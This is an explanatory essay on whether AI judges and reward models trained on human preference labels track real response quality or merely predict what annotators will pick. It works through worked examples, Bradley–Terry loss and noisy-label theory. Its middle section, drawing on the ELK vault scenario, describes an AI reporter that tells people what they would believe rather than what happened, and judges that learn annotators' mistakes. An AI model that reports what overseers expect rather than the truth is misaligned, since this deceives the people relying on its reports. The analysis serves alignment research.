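# Do trained AI judges track response quality or predict what annotators will say?

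## How AI judges are trained on human verdicts

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the responses of other AI models, usually language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually make a judge by fitting a model to many thousands of human verdicts, which are records of which of two responses to the same request a person thought was better. A model made this way is called a trained judge. It can quickly and cheaply score responses that no person has read, and developers now rely on these scores at several points in building and testing AI systems.

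### What developers use judges for

A program can check some responses without a judge, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running a piece of code to see whether it works. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no such test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify. A developer can't easily write down what makes one story better than another either, but people can compare two stories. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of the value of comparisons to the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

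The simplest use of a judge is to score test results. To find out whether a new model improves on the old one, a developer has both answer the same requests and counts how often the judge scores the new one higher. Because language models can give a different response each time they run, a developer can also generate, say, sixteen responses to one request and show the user only the one the judge scores highest. This is called best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using judges to filter training data.

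The most consequential use of AI judges is in training other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained generates responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, whether or not they are good.

### Where the labels come from

AI judges are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt (the user's request), two responses to it, and a label recording which response the annotators judged better. Companies publish little about how they collect these pairs, and Lambert counts the collection among the most opaque parts of the process. A large public exception is the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2025.

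Wang and colleagues took real user requests from two public archives of chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 language models, using two different models for each request. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They could mark one response as slightly better, better or much better, or mark neither as valid, and they explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check a claim but could not use a language model. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Judging science answers required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. The collection holds about 40,000 pairs.

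Each label in the dataset combines several annotators' verdicts. The team threw out any pair of responses that an annotator had marked as having no valid response, then averaged the three verdicts that agreed most closely and rounded the result. Suppose that three of five annotators preferred the first response, two of them clearly and one slightly, while the other two preferred the second. The team would keep the first three verdicts and drop the other two, so the final label would be "Response 1 is better", with no record that two annotators disagreed.

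According to Lambert, the most common practice is to simplify the label further by dropping the strength of the preference and keeping only which response the annotators chose and which they rejected. Meta used preference strength when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Lambert also warns that the chosen response is often incorrect. Both responses may be wrong, with the annotator picking the one that is less wrong or clearer.

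Commercial labelling works in much the same way. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) draws on leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses. One instruction guide says that an excellent response should "provide helpful and accurate assistance" and also be clear, natural and "appropriately warm", so the annotator has to weigh accuracy against warmth.

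Annotators do this against the clock. The 29 professionals who worked on *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language judges, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes, and could use any tool they needed to check facts. Others have had far less time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that people who rated Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, more than half of those who worked to an allotted time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. (The survey covers data work in general, not only the comparison of responses.)

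Some labels do not record an honest opinion. A contractor interviewed for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. This is one person's account and does not show how common the practice is.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A label gives the result of a single contest. To get from many such results to a score for any response, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden strength p, and the probability that response A beats response B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Here "beats" means only that an annotator picks it. If one writes each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the formula takes its usual form:

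P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

A reward model is a trained judge that computes r. To build one, developers typically take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They then adjust the network so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

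Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response falls behind.

Take a prompt that asks which planet has the most moons. Response A gives the right answer, Saturn, in one line. Response B is a confident paragraph about Jupiter. Early in training the reward model happens to score A at 1.0 and B at 1.4, and the annotator has picked A. The difference is −0.4, so the model puts the probability of that verdict at 0.40, and the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.91 (with natural logarithms). The slope of this loss with respect to each score has size 1 − P, here 0.60, and it points upward for A and downward for B in the direction that reduces the loss. If the two scores could move freely by exactly that amount at each step, they would separate like this:

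| | r(A) | r(B) | P(A beats B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| After one step | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| After two steps | 1.91 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The steps shrink as the prediction approaches the label. In a real network, the scores cannot change independently because they all come from the same weights. An update that raises the score of A also raises the scores of other responses that the network represents in a similar way. Without this effect, a reward model could not score new responses. But it also means that one label could train the model to favor correct answers, short answers, or answers that mention Saturn, and only the other pairs in the data can separate these possibilities.

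Now suppose the annotator was in a hurry and picked B, even though B is wrong. The loss becomes −log σ(1.4 − 1.0), or 0.51, and the same procedure pushes B's score further above A's. The label alone determines which response goes into the formula as chosen and which as rejected, so quality affects training only to the extent that it affected the annotator. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related criticism that the objective models the preference label without capturing what determined the preference, so the reward model has to fall back on patterns across similar pairs.

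The same holds when several annotators judge one pair and each verdict enters the data separately. If they split seven to three in favour of A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 0.7 probability of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that, in general, minimising this loss brings the model's win probabilities into line with the win rates in the human labels. Formally, then, the model is trained to predict what annotators will choose, although a model fitted to faulty labels can still rank responses by quality under some conditions.

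### Generative judges and prompted judges

A reward model outputs only a score. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, usually after reading both responses together. Developers hope that writing the assessment will help the judge catch errors that a reward model would miss. But generative judges, like reward models, are trained mostly on human verdicts.

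*GRAM* (2025) describes a judge that outputs only the letter A or B, with a loss that depends on the probability it gives the labeled letter. *LitBench* (2025), which deals with creative writing, includes a judge of this kind and another that reasons first, which is trained on rationales generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), the judge generates an explanation and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it based on whether the verdict matches the recorded preference. A poor explanation therefore earns as much reward as a good one if it ends in the annotator's choice. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to supervise the reasoning itself with critiques written by people. These are expensive to collect, so the method is designed for training data in which only a small fraction of the pairs have a critique and the rest have only a label.

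A prompted judge is a general language model that gets no training for the task. A developer gives it instructions and two responses, and asks it to name the better one. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should not let the length of the responses influence its verdict.

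This approach usually still depends on annotators indirectly, because the general model has been through preference training of its own. Wang and colleagues name DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen among the model families that use RLHF, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025. A model that has learned to write what annotators approve of may well apply some of the same preferences when it judges. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much, because the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is not public.

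UltraFeedback, a widely used collection from 2023, took its labels from GPT-4, prompted to judge responses, instead of from people. A reward model trained on those labels learns GPT-4's verdicts along with its faults, such as its known tendency to prefer its own responses.

### Label accuracy

To test a trained judge, developers normally hold back some of the labelled pairs during training, then measure how often the judge agrees with the labels on them. This rate is the judge's label accuracy. A reward model agrees with a label when it gives the chosen response the higher score, so guessing would yield 50 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such held-out tests, together with checks on calibration and downstream behaviour, rather than treating raw scores as absolute measurements.

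Researchers also measure agreement with other groups of people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. They left out ties. They also measured how often a judge picks a verifiably correct response over an incorrect one, such as code that passes its tests over code that fails them. This is a form of quality accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the response that is better by an independent check. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark on correctness because preferences, whether of people or models, introduce subjectivity.

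Held-out labels show whether a judge has merely memorised its training pairs. They are much less useful for detecting habits that the annotators share, because the same annotator pool labelled both the training and test pairs, with the same instructions and the same few minutes per task. If those annotators lean toward long answers, a judge that has learned the same preference will match more of their labels. In the preference dataset that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used to train a reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, surface cues such as length and formatting do help to predict the chosen response. A judge that agrees with 75 per cent of held-out labels might therefore be detecting the better response or predicting what this group of annotators will approve of, mistakes included, and label accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

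## The difference between tracking quality and predicting verdicts

Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20 per cent discount, and a user asks for the original price. One response gives the right answer, $100, in a single line. The other works out in neat numbered steps that 20 per cent of 80 is 16, and concludes that the coat used to cost $96. That is wrong because the shop took 20 per cent off the original price, not off the $80. An annotator in a hurry could still easily pick the second response, since it looks more thorough and each calculation in it is correct.

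A judge tracks quality if its verdicts would change when quality changed and stay the same when only other features changed. Such a judge picks the short response, which answers $100, and would still pick it if someone removed the numbering from the other response. It would switch if someone corrected the $96 and put a mistake into the short response. A judge predicts verdicts if it gives the verdict annotators would give, even when they are wrong. This judge picks the $96 answer. It would switch if someone added a line to the short response pointing out that 20 per cent off $100 is $80, because annotators would then see which answer was right, although the answer itself had not changed.

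Both definitions describe what a judge would do across many cases, so they require no assumptions about what it wants or understands. The same judge can track quality in arithmetic and predict verdicts in medicine. A judge that tracks quality and one that predicts verdicts would choose the same response on most pairs, because annotators usually pick the better one. Their choices would differ only on conflict cases, the pairs where annotators don't pick the better response. Even a large test set can't distinguish the two judges if it has no conflict cases.

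A judge may also neither track quality nor predict verdicts. If annotators lean toward long answers, a judge may favor length more strongly than any of them does. If the wrong answer about the coat ran to two pages of repetition, annotators would lose patience and pick the short answer, but a judge that goes by length would still pick the wrong one.

| Right answer ($100) | Wrong answer ($96) | Annotators pick | Judge that tracks quality | Judge that predicts verdicts | Judge that follows length |
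|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps | One line | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| One line | Clear steps | $96 | $100 | $96 | $96 |
| One line | Two pages of repetition | $100 | $100 | $100 | $96 |

A judge can get part of its accuracy on ordinary test sets from surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple predictors only the surface form of paired responses. The predictors matched between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench.

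### Why the labels do not settle which judge results

AI alignment researchers worked on this problem before trained judges were common, mostly in thought experiments about AI systems that know more than their trainers. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano imagines a system that learns both to make money and to answer questions about the world. For the second task, people supply answers only to questions they can answer reliably. The hope is that the system learns to answer honestly to the best of its ability, which Christiano calls the intended policy. For example, if it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it will report the merger when asked. But a system that predicts how a person would answer does just as well in training, and then gives poor answers to questions people can't work out.

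Changing the training objective may not solve the problem, because the system could learn to do whatever scores well under the new one. Christiano calls this more general behaviour the instrumental policy. A system that follows it answers well only where good answers lower its training loss. If the loss rewards agreement with people's labels, following this policy means predicting their verdicts.

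Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016). In his example, one person puts objects in front of an AI system's camera, and another presses a button whenever a strawberry appears. The trainers want the system to learn what a strawberry is, but the strawberry affects the button press only through what the second person sees and judges. If a plastic strawberry fools that person, the labels fit the concept "whatever this person takes for a strawberry" but not the concept "strawberry". In preference data, response quality likewise affects the label only through the annotator's approval.

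*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to follow completely. The danger arises with more complicated plans, where a thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

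A simplifying assumption is that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. They can use the variables they observe to work out how likely different values of the others are. A reporter could then produce its answers in two ways.

The *direct translator* takes everything the predictor has worked out, including any theft, and converts it from the predictor's variables into the concepts people use. If the predictor represents the vault as a list of points in space and what is at each one, the direct translator searches the list for the diamond and reports where it is.

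The *human simulator* takes only the footage, the planned actions and the predicted footage as input. It predicts what a person who saw these would believe, and gives that belief as its answer. When the camera shows a picture of the diamond, its answer is that the diamond is safe.

In scenes where people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers. They therefore have the same loss, so the training data don't favor one over the other.

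Mistakes in the labels break the tie in favour of the simulator, and the loss for reward models, −log of the probability given to the recorded verdict, shows by how much. Take 1,000 labelled pairs, 50 of them conflict cases, and let each judge give a probability of 0.95 to the response it picks. The judge that predicts verdicts agrees with every label and has an average loss of 0.05. The judge that tracks quality disagrees with 50 labels at a cost of 3.0 each, which brings its average to 0.20. Without the conflict cases, both would average 0.05. (This assumes that the annotators' mistakes follow from something in the responses. No judge can foresee purely random slips, so they give the judge that predicts verdicts no such advantage.)

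More data of the same kind doesn't help. With a million pairs, 50,000 of them conflict cases, the averages are still 0.05 and 0.20. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider changing who supplies the labels. If the person who planned a break-in labelled the footage, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail to match the labels. But a reporter that made the best inference possible in human terms would still match them. AI assistants could teach the labellers more about the world, but the same problem would return wherever the predictor still had information that the best-informed person lacked. Similarly, specialists who replace crowd workers will label many conflict cases correctly, but a judge trained on their labels may still copy the specialists' mistakes.

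### Reasons to expect tracking anyway

Among models that fit the data equally well, training tends to find some more readily than others, and one reply to the argument is that it may find the honest one more readily. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a response to the vault problem, questions why a model trained on perfect answers would learn to predict what people think when it could learn to work out the answer. It argues that predicting people sounds simpler only because the phrase is short, since the model would still have to learn to reason as they do, and predicting them would be an extra step. It accepts that the more human biases show in the data, the more likely the model is to learn to predict people.

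Christiano and colleagues consider a similar reply about capacity, that a penalty on complexity might favour honesty because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the direct translator needs only a way to look up each human concept in the predictor. They answer that the model of human beliefs stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translation may become more and more complicated, so at some point simulating people takes less capacity.

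A penalty on computation is harder to dismiss, because the simulator has to work out from scratch what a person would infer from each scene, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The paper objects that the inferences needed in training may be too easy for this to matter. But it also says that this objection leaves much more hope than its others, and that a cleverly designed dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage.

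If training would favour the honest reporter on perfect data, it would still do so with some small number of wrong labels, and trainers could keep that number small. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, having an AI critic point out how the labellers might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that influence the result most. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Preference datasets have far more errors than this, because three to five people with a few minutes each will disagree much more often than once in 10,000 examples.

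Researchers disagree about how much these replies achieve. Christiano's impression was that many optimists expected to find some way to make capable models generalise as intended, while many alignment researchers were sceptical of the whole project. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which posed the vault problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The prizes went to proposals that overcame the objections published by then, and the organisers later described new objections.

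One family of proposals used the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, whether or not the diamond is there. A direct translator's answers vary with what happened, so trainers could reward a reporter for varying its answers. The organisers objected that a reporter could get the same reward by varying its answers at random.

### How far the argument applies to text judges

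The thought experiment fits trained judges only loosely. In the vault, the decisive fact is out of the camera's view and nobody has the true label. But the mistake about the coat is on the page, and an annotator with more time would probably find it. For many requests, a developer can also get the right answer from a source such as a calculator or a specialist, and add conflict cases with correct labels to the training data. Christiano and colleagues say that such labels would favour the direct translator, but in their problem no one can supply them for the scenes that matter most.

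A text judge also has no separate predictor that has learned about the world from cameras. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* stresses that a system trained only on questions and answers from people has no source for answers that people could not have given. Such a system would fail on hard questions because it lacked the ability to answer them, whatever it had learned to aim at. Trained judges fall between these two cases. Developers usually build them from language models, which have learned a great deal from other text before they see a label, though a judge may not use that knowledge. A judge that picks the $96 answer may have learned that annotators like numbered steps, or it may be bad at percentages.

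The argument about capacity also becomes less favourable to the honest judge. Copying a leaning toward long or confident answers takes little capacity, whereas simulating a person's whole view of the world takes a lot. A judge can add that leaning to a fairly good sense of quality without modelling the annotator at all. Real judges are therefore likely to be mixtures, and it matters how much each part contributes. The vault argument can't be used to estimate this, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case in which a training method fails and don't estimate how often such cases arise.

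### Essay grading and construct validity

Builders of the first automatic graders had already drawn this distinction. In December 1964, Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade, which used a computer to mark school essays. Page's 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, separates simulating the human rating, "without great concern" for how people arrive at it, from a true analysis of the essay. Page called the qualities that interest a human reader, such as aptness of word choice, *trins*, short for intrinsic. A computer usually could not measure trins, but it could measure *proxes*, approximations such as the proportion of uncommon words.

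Page's team had at least four teachers judge the overall quality of each of 272 essays by American high-school students. A program then counted 30 features of each essay, and the team used a standard statistical method to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. Average word length correlated with the ratings at 0.51, the use of common words at −0.48, the number of commas at 0.34 and essay length at 0.32. The 30 features together reached a correlation of 0.71. In a stricter test, the team fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. Correlations between pairs of the five graders (four teachers and the computer) ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page called the five indistinguishable for practical purposes.

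The programs succeeded by label accuracy, but Page noted that they largely ignored word order. Shuffling the sentences of a good essay would have left nearly every count unchanged, so the programs were not tracking the quality of an argument. They could still predict teachers' marks because, in ordinary essays, long words and commas went along with whatever the teachers admired. Education Week (1995) described a later version of the same approach and gave essay length as an example of a feature that goes with high marks from human raters.

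Students who know how a scoring program works can write essays to exploit it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) at the testing company ETS examined essays written to fool a scoring program and identified ways it could fail if used on its own. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman describes software built to show that a student could get high scores from any of several scoring programs with an incoherent paper, as long as it contained the right proxies. No teacher would approve of such papers, so in scoring them highly the programs, like the judge that follows length, matched neither quality nor the raters. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman recounts that advocates of automated scoring first defended it by how closely it replicated human scores, and that this defense proved insufficient.

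Page's program lacked what psychologists call construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure, rather than something that correlates with it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) reduces validity to two conditions: the attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the score. If the attribute is the soundness of an argument, Page's program failed the second condition, because a student could fix a muddled argument without changing any of the 30 features by much.

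A judge that predicts verdicts is harder to detect this way. Annotators notice many mistakes, so correcting a glaring one raises the judge's score, and quality does cause some of the variation in that score. Distinguishing this judge from one that tracks quality requires both correcting a mistake that annotators would have missed and changing something that impresses them without affecting quality.

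Chen and colleagues measure this in two ways. *Invariance* is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged. *Sensitivity* is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that changes that quality. Each is easy to achieve alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. So a judge that ignores length and bold type may still be bad at noticing mistakes.

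The team tested seven judges, apparently prompted rather than trained, on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided whether each edit to the text changed the correct verdict. When the judges were set to keep their verdicts after about 94 per cent of the edits that didn't change the correct verdict, they changed their verdicts after only 32 per cent of the edits that did. All seven were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim, such as from "this basin" to "all basins", than when it made the claim more certain, such as from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The result concerns one narrow quality, but it shows that stable verdicts can hide a judge's failure to respond to changes in what it is judging.

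### When quality is a matter of taste

Borsboom's other condition, that the attribute exists, is harder to settle for poems, jokes and tone. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (2017), a blog post about the paper, points out that no device can measure an attribute that does not exist. Perhaps a story has no quality apart from what readers think of it. If so, an annotator who prefers one story to another could not be mistaken in the way that someone who prefers the $96 answer is. There would be no conflict cases, and a judge could do no better than predict verdicts perfectly.

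There are good reasons to hold this view. Humour has no answer key, and two critics who disagree about a poem may have no further fact to settle the matter. A developer who overrules readers in the name of real quality may only be replacing their taste with the developer's own. Page took a similar position for practical purposes and used teachers' judgments of overall quality as the trins. When 32 teachers later rated essays, they agreed less about creativity than about most other traits. Page attributed the program's difficulty with creativity to these unreliable ratings rather than to the program.

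Even if quality consists in people's verdicts, it need not consist in the verdicts a particular dataset contains. A reader who skims two stories and picks the first may pick the second after reading both properly, and it is hard to see why the hasty verdict should be the one that counts. Labels also depend on who the annotators are. A joke written for seven-year-olds may delight them but seem weak to adult annotators.

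Some labels may not record an opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered without holding a view, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They think many comparisons, especially between responses that clearly differ in quality, do reflect stable preferences. They worry about contested matters, including what makes a response appropriate or supportive. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Annotators may also interpret the same word differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

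The paper suggests testing whether a preference stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the options are reordered. On matters of taste, a judge can track quality in a modest sense by matching its intended audience's settled verdicts, meaning those the audience would stand by. A conflict case is a pair on which a hurried label differs from the settled verdict. Where the audience has no settled verdict, there is nothing to track, and a judge that confidently picks a winner is predicting noise or a habit of the annotators.

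### What tracking means for different tasks

The test for whether a judge tracks quality therefore depends on the task and on who or what can determine which response is better.

| Task | Example | What a judge must follow to track quality | Example of a conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Arithmetic, code with tests | The result of the check | Annotators pick neat code that fails its tests |
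| Expert-verifiable | Medical or legal advice | What specialists would conclude after careful work | Annotators pick confident advice that a doctor would reject |
| Matter of taste | Jokes, stories, tone | What the intended audience would stand by | Annotators skim and pick a story they would like less on a proper reading |

The independent checks become less certain further down the table. Running the code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though the tests may miss a fault. Specialists disagree with each other and make mistakes, so a judge that disagrees with them is not always wrong. For taste, the check is itself a set of verdicts, collected more carefully and from the right people.

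Whether a feature is superficial also depends on what the judge is evaluating. Chen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes only a text's tone. The edit should change the verdict if the question is about tone, but not if the question is whether a claim fits its evidence. Similarly, a judge that penalizes a curt answer may be tracking quality if the user is grieving, but probably isn't if the user only asked the price of a coat.

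Many requests also mix the three. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about the planets wants the planets in the right order, nothing that will keep a four-year-old awake, and some charm. A judge may check the order against facts it has learned, but choose between two endings based on what annotators have liked before.

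## When fitting imperfect labels recovers quality

A judge trained on labels that are wrong a quarter of the time won't necessarily be wrong that often. If annotators make mistakes at random, the mistakes cancel out over many examples, and the judge can end up right on every pair. But if their mistakes on some kind of pair are mostly in the same direction, the judge can end up wrong on every pair of that kind. Both judges may have reasonably high label accuracy.

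### Bounds on quality accuracy

Assume that one response in each pair is better, and that a label or a judge is wrong when it picks the other. Let a be the share of labels that are right, A the judge's label accuracy and Q its quality accuracy. Since there are only two responses to pick from, the judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If x is the share of pairs on which both are right, the other shares follow:

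| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | x | a − x |
| Label wrong | 1 − a − A + x | A − x |

Adding up the column where the judge is right gives Q = 2x + 1 − a − A. None of the four shares can be negative, so x can't exceed a or A, and it can't fall below zero or below a + A − 1. Putting these limits into the formula for Q gives

|a + A − 1| ≤ Q ≤ 1 − |a − A|

With a = 0.75 and A = 0.80, Q can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. Out of 100 pairs, 25 have wrong labels, and the judge disagrees with 20 labels. In the best case, all 20 disagreements fall on wrong labels. The judge is then right on 95 pairs, those 20 and the 75 with correct labels, and repeats only five of the annotators' mistakes. In the worst case, all 20 disagreements fall on correct labels. The judge then makes 20 mistakes of its own and repeats all 25 of the annotators' mistakes, so it is right on 55 pairs.

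When the judge and the label agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference between the judge's accuracy, Q, and the labels' accuracy, a, comes from the pairs where they disagree. Specialists can therefore resolve the uncertainty with fairly little work by checking only those pairs. If 20 pairs in 100 are disputed, and specialists find the judge right on 14 and the label right on six, Q is 0.08 higher than a. If a is 0.75, Q is 0.83.

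The two bounds meet when A is 1. A judge that agreed with every label would have a quality accuracy of exactly 0.75, because it would repeat every mistake in the labels.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Where a judge falls within the bounds depends largely on how the wrong labels are distributed. Suppose a judge has unlimited data and is flexible enough to learn a separate verdict for each kind of pair, where two pairs are of the same kind if they are alike in every feature the judge can detect. Training matches the judge's probabilities to the split in the labels, so the judge prefers whichever response most labels favour. If the same sort of response is always better within a kind, the judge is right about that kind whenever more than half of the labels for it are right.

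Now suppose annotators pick the wrong response on 25 per cent of pairs of every kind, perhaps because they sometimes click the wrong button. This is random label error, which is unrelated to any feature of the responses. The better response still gets 75 per cent of the labels for every kind of pair, so the judge always picks it and has a quality accuracy of 100 per cent. Its label accuracy is only 75 per cent, because it disagrees with every wrong label.

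A judge with perfect quality accuracy would agree with 75 per cent of these labels. No judge could do better, because nothing in the responses shows which labels are slips. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a general version of this limit for errors that don't depend on the input. Random error also shrinks the measured differences between judges. A judge with 90 per cent quality accuracy would agree with 70 per cent of these labels, so losing ten points of quality accuracy lowers label accuracy by only five.

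In a second dataset, labels are again right 75 per cent of the time, but the errors depend on a feature of the responses. Four-fifths of the pairs are ordinary, and annotators label 85 per cent of them correctly. In the remaining fifth, the worse response is long but wrong, like the numbered steps that arrive at $96 for the coat, and annotators label only 35 per cent of these pairs correctly. The judge learns the majority label for each kind of pair, so it picks the better response in ordinary pairs and the long, wrong one in the others. Its label accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 81 per cent, and its quality accuracy is 80 per cent.

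| Type of error | Labels right, ordinary pairs | Labels right, wrong-but-long pairs | Labels right, overall | Judge's label accuracy | Judge's quality accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Systematic, majority still right | 80% | 55% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Systematic, majority wrong | 85% | 35% | 75% | 81% | 80% |

On held-out labels from the second dataset, a judge that always picked the better response would score 75 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the judge misled by length. A developer who chose by label accuracy would therefore discard the better judge and keep one that fails on every pair in which the longer response is wrong.

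The middle row of the table shows that systematic error can be harmless. Length still misleads annotators there, but never more than half of them, and the judge gets every pair right.

A judge that could detect mistakes but not length would also learn to favour the better response. It couldn't separate the two kinds of pair, and 75 per cent of the labels across both favour the better response. But language models detect length easily, and real annotators tend to favour longer responses.

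The judge's label accuracy (A) is 81 per cent, but only 75 per cent of the labels are right (a), so the judge and the label must both be wrong on at least A − a of the pairs, or 6 per cent. The actual figure in this example is 13 per cent. When A exceeds a by more than chance could explain in a finite test set, the judge has learned some of the annotators' mistakes. This test requires an independent estimate of a. Agreement among annotators cannot provide one, because on the wrong-but-long pairs they mostly agree on the wrong response.

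### Theorems on learning from noisy labels

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as classification with noisy labels, in which each input has a true class and a recorded class that may differ from it. For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the classes are "the first is better" and "the second is better".

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) considers labelling errors whose probability depends only on the true class. The error rates for the two classes must add up to less than 1, and the learner must know them or choose values by cross-validation, which means testing several on held-out data. Training with a corrected loss then brings the error on true labels towards the lowest possible as the data and the flexibility of the model grow. One correction replaces the loss for each recorded label with a weighted combination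 of the losses for both possible labels, with weights chosen so that its average over possible labelling errors equals the loss on the true label. In a synthetic test with 40 per cent of labels corrupted, the corrected methods classified over 88 per cent of cases correctly.

Without a correction, unequal error rates shift the classifier's decision threshold. For example, annotators who tend to favour the response they read first might mislabel 10 per cent of pairs in which the first is better and 40 per cent of pairs in which the second is better. Under a formula derived by Natarajan and colleagues, the best predictor of these labels picks the first response whenever it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being better, although the correct threshold is 50 per cent.

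Developers can easily avoid this problem in preference data by shuffling the order of the responses. A reward model that scores each response separately then has no access to position, so for it the two rates average out to 25 per cent. Shuffling also makes the two classes equally common. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), this is the only case in which noisy labels with unknown error rates determine the best classifier, provided the errors don't depend on the input.

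Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, allow the error rate to vary from one input to the next. They require it to be below one half for every input and the same for both true classes. The classifier that best predicts the noisy labels is then also the best classifier for the true labels, and the loss needs no correction. They also bound the cost of falling short of it:

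excess error on true labels ≤ excess error on noisy labels / (1 − 2ρ)

Excess error is a judge's error beyond that of the best possible classifier, and ρ is the highest label error rate for any input. If ρ is 0.25, a judge that falls one point short of the best achievable label accuracy is at most two points short of the best quality accuracy. If ρ is 0.45, it could be up to ten points short. The theorem doesn't cover the second worked dataset, because the label error rate on wrong-but-long pairs is 0.65.

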